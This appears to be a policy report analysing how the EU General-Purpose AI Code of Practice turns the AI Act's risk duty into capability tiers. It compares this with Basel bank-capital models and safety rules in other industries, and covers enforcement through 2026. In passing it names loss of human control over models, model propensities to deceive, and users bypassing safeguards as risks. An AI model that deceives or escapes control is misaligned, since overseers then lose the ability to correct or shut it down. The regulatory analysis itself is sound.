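Banks need capital, mainly money from shareholders, to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimums that countries write into law. A bank's basic requirement is 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Regulators fixed the weights in the first Basel agreement in 1988. A loan to any ordinary company counted in full, and most home loans counted at half their value, however reliable the borrower was.

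Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004, let banks with their supervisors' approval use internal models. A bank could estimate the probability that a borrower would default, and large banks could also estimate how much they would then lose. A formula converted these estimates into a capital requirement, which was supposed to cover the losses in all but one year in 1,000. For home loans, the formula was:

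capital = loss given default × (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate)

The formula calculates the bad-year rate from the average rate and an assumption about how strongly borrowers default together. Suppose a bank has $100 million of home loans, expects to lose 20 percent of any loan that defaults, and estimates an average default rate of 1 percent. The formula gives a bad-year rate of about 11 percent, so the bank needs about $2 million of capital. If the bank had estimated 0.5 percent instead, the bad-year rate would be 6.7 percent and it would need only $1.25 million. Halving the estimate cuts the required capital by 38 percent. A bank with less capital can usually offer its shareholders a higher return.

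Supervisors found that banks gave different risk estimates for the same borrowers. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large international banks estimated the risk of the same companies, banks and governments. The committee calculated that switching to the typical estimate could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 percent by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though for 22 of the 32 banks the change was within one point. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were.

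The disagreement does not prove that banks were manipulating the figures, since defaults by large companies and governments are too rare to show which estimate is right. The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights across a wider group of banks reflected real differences in what they owned. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, provides stronger evidence of a problem. It found that German banks' models systematically underestimated defaults after Basel II. The banks also charged higher interest on loans whose capital requirements came from these models, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied.

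Checking the models is possible but takes a lot of time and work. The European Central Bank spent about five years reviewing them at 65 banks. Its 200 investigations produced more than 5,800 findings, and the resulting corrections and restrictions added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets.

### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee completed Basel III, which limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5 percent of the figure produced by the regulators' standard weights. Suppose the standard weights give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion. The bank has to use $72.5 billion, so its basic capital requirement is $5.8 billion instead of $4 billion, and lowering its default estimates further would not reduce it.

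The Committee also restricted models where data was scarce. Banks can no longer use their own estimates of losses on loans to other banks and large companies, although they can still estimate the probability of default. For most loans, that estimate cannot be below 0.05 percent. Banks kept more freedom for home loans and other consumer lending, where they have data on many more defaults.

Some banks object that the floor ignores differences in risk. A bank whose home loans have performed well for decades may have to hold as much capital as one whose loans are riskier. It then has less reason to prefer safe borrowers, which is the problem Basel II was meant to solve. Supporters of the floor accept some imprecision because the floor protects against models that understate a bank's risk.

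Adoption has been uneven. The EU began applying the floor at 50 percent in January 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5 percent in 2030. The UK's version is due to take effect in January 2027. Canada moved early, but in February 2025 its regulator paused further increases until further notice, leaving the floor at 67.5 percent. In 2023, US regulators proposed going further than Basel by stopping large banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk. Banks fought the proposal, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to replace it with a milder one.

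### When a probability survives

| Industry | Duty | Number | What inspectors mainly check | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | Upper limit of 1 in 1,000 deaths a year for workers | Relevant good practice | Most employers cannot estimate small risks, and the limits rarely matter |
| Aviation | Make catastrophic failures extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Calculations for hardware, process objectives for software | Parts have known failure rates, but software errors do not |
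| US nuclear power | Provide adequate protection | Core damage no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, as a goal | Engineering rules, with many findings graded by added risk | Plants have component data, and the NRC has its own models |
| Banking | Hold enough capital for the bank's risks | Losses should exceed capital in no more than 1 year in 1,000 | Banks' models, subject to the output floor | Banks gain from low estimates, and supervisors struggle to check them |

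Comparisons within an industry are the most informative, because the regulator and the firms stay the same. Aircraft engineers calculate failure probabilities for pumps but not for software, and the main difference is that they have failure data for pumps. Basel III also left banks with more freedom to estimate risk themselves for home loans than for loans to large companies, which rarely default. In both industries, regulators restricted or abandoned firms' estimates where there were few failures.

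Engineers can estimate the probability of a disaster from data on smaller failures. Nuclear engineers had few meltdowns to study, but they could combine the failure rates of components with a model of how the plant works. This requires an agreed method, which nuclear regulators lacked at first. The NRC issued guidance on using risk estimates for license changes more than 20 years after Rasmussen's study. HSE's advice on housing also depends on an agreed method, which specifies the hypothetical resident and the levels of risk that matter.

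Banks had plenty of data on ordinary loans and an agreed formula, but supervisors still ended up limiting the models' results. The banks chose many of the inputs, profited from low estimates and had more people working on the models than their supervisors did. Nuclear plant owners also benefit from low estimates, but the NRC can compare the owners' estimates with its own. A probability-based duty is therefore more likely to last if the regulator can recalculate the probability, especially where a wrong answer would save the firm money.

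Four industries are too few to show that these conditions are always necessary. Even in industries that met them, regulators kept a safeguard that did not depend on the probability estimate. The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and the NRC still requires several layers of protection, however low the calculated risk.

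## How did the EU Code of Practice turn a risk duty into capability tiers?

Like the regulators of aircraft software, the experts who wrote the EU Code of Practice lacked the failure data to estimate probabilities reliably. They still required a probability estimate but gave it a smaller role. If a provider (a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) signs the Code, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. But for the gravest risks, it must use tiers based on what the model can do to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

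### Capabilities in the AI Act

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify how much systemic risk is too much.

The AI Act tied this duty to capabilities before anyone drafted the Code. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵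 computing operations.

The Act therefore uses capabilities to define which models and risks the duty covers. It doesn't require a provider to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a particular level of capability. The Code also brought capabilities into the decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

### From a risk estimate to a tier

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments on safety and security, most of them divided into more detailed "measures". A provider that signs must write a framework, its general policy for managing systemic risk. For each model, the provider then identifies the risks, analyzes them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

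Every provider has to consider four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy, public mental health or the environment.

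Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, which closely follows the Act's definition of risk. The estimate can be a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate". The provider must use methods that are at least state of the art, although the field has not agreed on what those are.

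Measure 4.1 is stricter about tiers, which must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". The provider may also include other elements in the definition, such as risk estimates and the model's propensities, for example a tendency to deceive. The chapter's glossary describes a tier as corresponding to a certain level of systemic risk. The provider therefore uses a capability to measure a level of risk and must justify the match between them.

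If capability tiers do not suit a risk, the provider may use other criteria, unless it is one of the four specified risks. For example, a provider would not be following the Code if it judged biological risk only by whether the yearly probability of a catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000. It could use that limit only in addition to a capability tier.

Providers must also leave a safety margin when they compare the model with their tiers. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that did not reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that someone might bypass. Providers choose the size of the margin themselves.

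Measure 4.2 requires providers to act on the comparison. A provider may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code here goes further than the text of Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not mention stopping.

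### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model called Larch. The developer's framework defines tiers for biological risk using a test of 100 laboratory problems, on which trained virologists average 40. The chapter sets no test or score, so the developer chose these itself.

| Tier | Score | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 40 | Ordinary rules of use |
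| 2 | 40 to 69 | Filters that block dangerous questions about pathogens |
| 3 | 70 or more | No release until the developer has stronger safeguards |

The developer first writes scenarios, including one in which someone with basic laboratory training uses Larch to grow a dangerous virus. It then reviews research on past attacks and tests Larch, which scores 37. The evaluators have to draw out as much of Larch's ability as the attacker could, so they give it software tools and test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

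That score alone would put Larch in tier 1. But the developer adds a safety margin of five points, because users often find ways to get better results from a model after its release. It therefore treats Larch as if it had scored 42, which is in tier 2, and installs the filters. The margin lets the developer account for uncertainty about the risk in test points, without knowing the probability of an attack.

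Measure 3.4 still requires an estimate, so the developer asks two analysts for one. The first assumes that 20 people a year will seriously try to build a biological weapon, and that Larch without filters would raise each person's chance of success by 2 in 1,000. The second assumes five people and an increase of 2 in 10,000. They agree that the filters would remove 99 percent of the increase. The added yearly probability of a successful attack is then about:

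- 20 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 4 in 10,000 for the first analyst;
- 5 × 0.0002 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 for the second.

The estimates differ by a factor of 40, but whether that affects the release depends on the developer's framework. The table compares a framework that uses only test scores with one that also requires an estimated yearly risk below 1 in 10,000.

| Framework | Estimate of 4 in 10,000 | Estimate of 1 in 100,000 |
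|---|---|---|
| Test scores only | Release with filters, if the developer can justify the risk | Release with filters |
| Test scores and a probability limit | No release until the estimated risk falls | Release with filters |

Even if the developer's framework is based only on test scores, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to take the whole risk analysis into account, including the estimate, and to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must include the estimate and compare the risk with and without safeguards. Officials could ask why the developer considered a risk of 4 in 10,000 acceptable, but if it reported the risk as "moderate", they might not be able to tell which analyst it had believed.

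A high risk estimate can thus lead the developer to add safeguards or rewrite its tiers, but a low one cannot remove the need for a capability tier. Suppose the developer planned to give Larch only to ten vetted researchers, and both analysts put the yearly risk below 1 in a million. Larch would still be in tier 2 because of its score. The framework could have specified lighter safeguards for restricted releases or combined the score with a risk estimate, but it could not have relied on the analysts' estimates alone.

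### How the wording changed

The code went through three drafts before the final text, and each described the tiers differently. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) required providers to sort potentially dangerous capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, noted that safeguards would depend on these tiers.

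The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in December, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March.

| Text | How a provider could define a tier |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | By the severity of capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk |
| December 2024 | By capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, or a combination |
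| March 2025 | By capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, quantitative risk estimates, or a combination |
| July 2025 | By capabilities, with propensities, risk estimates and other metrics as optional additions |

Under the March draft, a provider could have defined a biological risk tier as a yearly probability of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000, without mentioning capabilities. The version published four months later required the definition to include capabilities.

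The drafters did not move steadily away from probability. In March they added quantitative risk estimates to the list of options and told providers to state their estimates in numbers where possible and appropriate. They included a sample sentence giving the percentage likelihood that a model would cause a certain loss in euros. Estimates also had to be comparable with the provider's criteria for acceptable risk. The final chapter more explicitly requires providers to estimate both probability and severity, but it does not encourage them to use numbers rather than words.

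The drafters also removed a requirement, found in the December and March drafts, that providers identify at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. The March draft gave the example of a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organization. Such a model would require a level of security that did not yet exist.

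The final chapter instead requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. A provider whose model reaches its highest tier must therefore define a higher one. It must still explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it no longer has to designate any tier as unacceptable. This gives it more freedom than the March draft did, even though it has less choice in how to define the tiers.

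### Who asked for the changes

The drafts contain little evidence of which companies or campaigners prompted these changes. The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. In their explanatory notes, they attribute changes to "stakeholder feedback" or "some respondents" without giving names.

The December draft required tiers for every identified risk and, where possible, a "fixed and comparable scale" for all providers. According to the notes, some stakeholders objected that tiers might not suit every risk, so in March the drafters made tiers optional for risks outside the main list. They also dropped the common scale, explaining that it contradicted providers' freedom to define tiers differently. That reason became weaker in July, when the drafters required every provider to define tiers for the main risks by capability, but they did not restore the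 common scale.

Another change, to the forecasting requirement, comes closest to explaining the switch to capabilities. The December draft required providers to forecast when they would reach each tier. Stakeholders replied that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict than capabilities. The drafters accepted this in March and required forecasts only for tiers that depend on capabilities. The same argument would support defining the tiers themselves by capability, but the drafters did not do so until later.

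The European technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, published its comments on the first draft. ACM Europe TPC (2024) wanted safeguards to match the probability and impact of each risk, which is closer to the Act's definition than to the final tiers. It also asked the drafters to remove automated AI research from the list of systemic risks. The December draft kept it as part of the risk of losing human oversight, but no longer as a separate risk. The committee may have influenced that decision, though the notes do not mention it.

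Samwald and colleagues included no change notes in the final chapter and gave no reason for making capabilities compulsory. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice with streamlined risk measures*, reported in June that companies had received a shorter draft, so they saw at least one version between the March draft and the final text. They may have asked then for capabilities to be made compulsory, but that is a guess.

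Another explanation doesn't depend on lobbying. Most frontier developers already used capability thresholds, and Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs, had recommended them for the time being in a 2024 paper with Koessler and Schuett. At least one drafter therefore knew the case for them, although Anderljung worked in the governance group, not the risk assessment group.

### From "enough time" to 20 business days

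The Code also makes smaller open-ended duties more specific. For example, the chapter repeats the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay", then sets deadlines that depend on what happened.

| Open-ended term | Detail in the final chapter |
|---|---|
| Adequate time for evaluations | For example, at least 20 business days |
| Suitable expertise | For example, a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field |
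| Reporting without undue delay | An initial report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Attackers who do not work for a state | About ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million |

The evaluation period hardened gradually. In December the drafters wrote that evaluators should have "enough time" and gave no number. In March they suggested that at least 20 business days could indicate that a team had enough time for most risks and methods. The final chapter gives the same figure as an example, but more firmly calls the period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

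A provider may still allow less time for a simple test, and it should allow more for a new or difficult one. But it can cite the chapter to support giving evaluators 20 days, while it would have to explain why 12 were enough. Few providers will allow 40 days if a competitor could release a model four weeks sooner, so 20 days could become both the minimum and the usual maximum, much as lobbyists in Morse's example tend to spend exactly $10.

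Measure 8.1 requires providers to define clearly who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under an explicit safe harbor, regulators presume that a provider has done so if it assigns the responsibilities in the way the measure lists, as appropriate for the risks. The listed assignments, which lawyers can check on an organization chart, include a board committee to oversee the work and a senior executive to monitor it who does not also run research or product development.

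For cybersecurity, Appendix 4 pairs objectives with methods. One objective is to prevent unauthorized access to a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in storage or transit. The listed method is at least 256-bit encryption, with the keys on a dedicated security chip. Like a British employer that departs from good practice, a provider can use another method that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the substitution in its report to the AI Office.

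These security provisions moved from required precautions to a required result, then partly back. The December draft listed precautions that every provider had to take. After complaints that this was too prescriptive, the drafters made the lists illustrative in March and instead required providers to meet at least the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organization. In July they dropped that fixed level and let each provider define the attackers it must withstand, but they made the listed precautions the default again.

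The drafters also removed one large checklist, the December draft's "key performance indicators", which had numerical targets. Large providers would have spent 10 percent of their research staff's hours on exploratory safety research, and 75 percent of the evaluations in a report would have had to meet a high standard of validity. The March draft dropped the indicators, mostly because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that companies could have met the targets without achieving the targets' purpose.

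The final chapter mixes open-ended duties with precise procedures. It gives figures for working days and encryption strength, and requires providers to submit at least five sample outputs from each relevant test, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 lets a provider compare a new model with an older one instead of repeating everything. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a systemic risk, it is exempt from some of the Code's requirements.

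Suppose Larch's developer later makes a smaller version, Larch Mini. It can claim the exemption for biological risk if it meets these conditions:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which Larch Mini could cause biological harm.
- Larch Mini scores no higher than Larch on relevant benchmarks, which are standardized tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
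- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, such as weaker safeguards.

The developer then does not need to have outside evaluators test Larch Mini for biological risk before its release or give independent evaluators free access afterwards. If Larch Mini meets the conditions for every identified risk, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office updated reports every six months. The developer still has to do its own assessment and report on the model at release.

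If the developer let anyone download Larch Mini and remove its filters, it could be more dangerous than Larch despite its lower benchmark scores, and the last condition would probably exclude it. But the scores are the easiest condition to check, because an official can compare two columns of numbers in minutes. Deciding whether the developer should have foreseen a new scenario requires much more judgment.

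The reliability of the comparison depends on the older model. Larch can serve as the reference if it has been through the Code's full assessment and the AI Office has received its report. But a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can qualify without that assessment if its provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For such models, a record without known problems can replace a risk assessment, even though a short record is weak evidence of safety.

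The drafters knew that the exemption could be too generous. The December draft let providers do less testing if most AI safety researchers would expect two models to have very similar risks. In March the drafters narrowed this to models made directly from an approved one, for instance by compressing it or training it further, because they feared that a broad definition would open a "big loop-hole". In July they dropped the requirement that one model be made from the other. A provider can now use another company's model as the reference if the provider has enough information about that model.

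Comparing a new model with a reference model is practical because it is easier to judge whether one thing is riskier than another than to calculate how risky either is, as with a nuclear plant's broken pump. It also spares scarce external evaluators from retesting a weaker copy of a model they have already tested. But if each new model scored slightly higher than its predecessor and then became the reference for the next, the tenth could be considerably more capable than the first. Although the provider would have to show at each step that the increase did not materially raise the risk, each increase might look too small to matter.

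Another exemption depends only on capabilities. A model needs none of the Code's cybersecurity protections if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it. A provider can establish this by comparing the two models, without estimating the probability of theft or resulting harm.

### What providers still have to justify

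The chapter can be read as a flexible way of carrying out the Act's risk duty, with capabilities only as a convenient unit of measurement. Providers write their own tiers, so another developer could start tier 2 at a score of 60 where Larch's developer chose 40. Each would have to justify its choice by explaining how the tiers keep individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. A good explanation would have to cover how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

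Other parts of the chapter support this reading. Its recitals, the introductory statements that guide interpretation, call for a "purposive" reading focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. When it is unclear which risks are systemic, they refer back to the probability and severity of harm. Providers will often have to use at least the state of the art, so a test that was good enough last year may not be now. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behavior, so completing a fixed list of tests is not enough.

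The chapter's recitals also describe a more efficient method as an advance that deserves consideration for wider adoption, if a provider can show that it is at least as safe. In a statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting described the Code as a voluntary tool that specifies one way to comply. The chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. How much it protects a provider in practice depends on the Code's legal force and on how the AI Office enforces it.

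These are good reasons not to call the chapter a checklist, but a purposive reading can more easily add to a provider's duties than override the plain wording of a measure. The AI Office could use such a reading to require Larch's developer to address a danger the laboratory test does not cover. A provider would find it much harder to argue that the chapter's purpose allows a biological tier based on probability alone, because Measure 4.1 requires tiers for that risk to be based on capabilities and rules out other criteria.

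The freedom to write different tiers may also matter less than it seems. The chapter defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a provider with unusual methods has a reason to move toward what its competitors do. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the chapter, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. Still, a company short of time can start from the template's headings, and the template's existence suggests that at least some companies want a form to complete.

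The Code has therefore changed what triggers a provider's safeguards more than it has fixed their content. Lawmakers chose the test, the pass mark and the safeguards in the imaginary test-X rule, whereas Larch's developer chose all three itself. If the developer had set tier 3 at 70 and Larch had then scored 72, it could have tried to raise the threshold to 80. It would have had to record the change, explain it and persuade the AI Office that a model scoring 79 was still acceptable. Officials could not have judged that from the test results alone, because they would also have needed some idea of how likely such a model was to contribute to an attack.

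## How binding is the EU Code, and what has enforcement added?

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act. But a provider that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the European Commission has suggested comparing them with the Code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines. Its first questions were mostly about security, outside testing and incidents, which officials can examine without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

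### What the Act gives to signatories

Article 55(2) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, gives providers of the most advanced models three ways to show they meet their systemic-risk duties. Article 53(4) does the same for the documentation and copyright duties of all general-purpose model providers.

| Route | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Code of practice | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears |
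| European harmonised standard | The provider gains a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers |
| The provider's own method | The provider must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses |

A code of practice does not give a presumption of conformity, although commentators have often written that it does. Lexis+ made this claim, as did an early version of *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, a guide on the popular EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. Recital 117 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also links the presumption to harmonised standards and describes codes only as a way to demonstrate compliance. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" that carry the presumption if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but a code of practice is not one of these.

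The difference matters when officials have doubts. Suppose Larch's developer has followed every measure in the Code, but the AI Office thinks Larch's filters are too weak. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, officials would have to prove their case. Following the Code gives the developer evidence to offer, but officials can weigh it against everything else they know. *AI Act Documents* quotes the Code's own statement that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

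In practice the Code may protect a provider better than that sentence suggests. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission's opinion confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The Commission would find it awkward to fine a provider for faithfully using a method it had endorsed. But the opinion did not approve the test, tiers or safety margin that Larch's developer chose for itself.

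No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models yet. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the early guide to codes gave August 2027 or later as the expected date for general-purpose standards. A standard could harden the duty more than the Code has. If it specified a laboratory test, a pass mark and a set of filters for biological risk, any developer that used them would be presumed to comply, and few would have reason to design their own.

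### Fines and other reasons to sign

Breaking the Code is not itself an offense. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to comply with a request for information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) notes. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

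Suppose Larch's developer signed the Code but then judged biological risk only by an estimated probability. It would have broken its commitment to use capability tiers, but the Commission could not fine it without also showing that it had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The article does not specify how much they count, but the Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it might treat them as a mitigating factor. It also said it would focus on whether signatories followed the Code, and that other providers might receive more requests for information and access to their models. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, likewise list potentially fewer audits and easier information requests among the benefits of signing.

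Signing the Code therefore gives a provider weaker legal protection than a true safe harbor would, but the provider has many of the same incentives to follow it. A lawyer cannot promise a client that following the Code will be enough, but can advise that it will probably make dealings with the regulator less burdensome and any fine smaller.

### What "general validity" would mean

Under Article 56, the Commission can go further and give a code "general validity" through an implementing act, a binding decision whose adoption involves a committee of member states. In its explanation of a separate code on labeling AI-generated content, the Commission treats this as a different step from finding a code adequate. The August 2025 opinion found the general-purpose Code adequate but did not give it general validity.

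The Act does not explain what general validity would mean for a provider that has not signed the Code. It could mean that the Code becomes compulsory for everyone or, more cautiously, that the whole EU recognizes the Code as one way to comply and leaves other ways open. Article 55(2) supports the cautious reading because it allows alternative means for providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code. EU data protection law also uses the phrase "general validity" for codes of conduct, which companies choose whether to join.

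Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if a code was late or inadequate. This gave providers a reason to help finish the Code even if they disliked parts of it, because they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act, left this system mostly intact. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not affect the start of enforcement for general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). However, it seems to have changed who assesses codes. *Article 56* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act) contains two versions of the relevant paragraph. In the original, the AI Office and the Board assess a code together. In what appears to be the amended version, the Commission assesses it and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since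 the AI Office is part of the Commission, the main effect is that the Board becomes an adviser instead of a joint decision-maker. The power to grant general validity appears unchanged.

### Who signed and who did not

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft and IBM also signed in 2025. Meta refused that July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to meet its transparency and copyright duties in another way.

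In the July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it expected providers that had not signed the Code to report the measures they had taken and explain how these comply with the Act. It suggested a "gap analysis" comparing these measures with those in the Code. A company that refuses to sign may therefore have to study the Code as closely as one that signs, and then justify each difference.

Suppose a developer that has not signed the Code manages biological risk by keeping the estimated yearly probability of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, with no capability tiers. The Act allows this if the method is adequate, although the Code does not. But a gap analysis would show that the developer had nothing corresponding to the Code's tiers, and the developer would have to persuade officials that its probability estimate was an adequate replacement. A developer with capability tiers would not have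 to make that argument.

### Numbers for "general-purpose"

The July 2025 guidelines also put figures on some of the Act's open terms. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, which leaves room for disagreement about whether a small model qualifies. The Commission therefore gave an indicative test under which a model is general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

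Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate this figure by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and trigger the presumption.

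The Commission also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If training Larch took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could use up to 10²⁵ more to adapt it without taking on a provider's duties. A much smaller modification could still remove safeguards or add a dangerous capability.

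These guidelines do not bind the courts, and the 10²³ test has exceptions, such as a model above the figure that can only transcribe speech. But a company can calculate a model's training computation before training it, whereas it would have to argue about the model's generality afterwards. The figures determine which companies have duties, not what those duties require. They are also another proxy, because computation indicates capability only roughly.

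### From dialogue to formal powers

Providers have had to comply for new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025.

In the meantime, the AI Office held private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It planned to intensify these dialogues, which remain its preferred first step, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They can settle misunderstandings quickly, but they can also harden a duty without a public record. If officials tell one provider that 20 days of testing is too short for a new biological evaluation, that provider will probably allow more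 time next time, but its competitors and the public may never learn why.

If dialogue fails, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, or have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 93, it can require risk mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission would therefore have to make an argument about risk and could not rely on a missing test report or an unusual tier alone.

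The AI Office has outside scientific help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist appointed as Lead Scientific Adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other providers' models.

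Critics still doubt that the Office has enough capacity. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The following month, several civil society groups and researchers argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Without that ability, the Office is likely to concentrate on procedure, as auditors do. If it could run the tests itself, it could also check capabilities, but it would still need other evidence to estimate the probability of an attack.

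### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's reading is that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or complied with "its three chapters another way". Legally, a provider that has not signed must comply with the Act, not the chapters. If officials organize their questions around the chapters, the Code will influence the answers of companies that rejected it.

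Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the main subjects to Euractiv. As Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor a model's use after its release.

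The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. According to Inside IT, Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests. Companies must answer, and if one does not, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

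Officials can check most answers on these subjects against documents. They can read an evaluator's contract to see what access it gives, and examine security records to see who can copy a model. None of the listed subjects requires the Commission to decide whether a provider's estimate of catastrophic risk is correct. The Article 55 questions may go further, since only summaries of them are public.

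### The first test of the Act's reach

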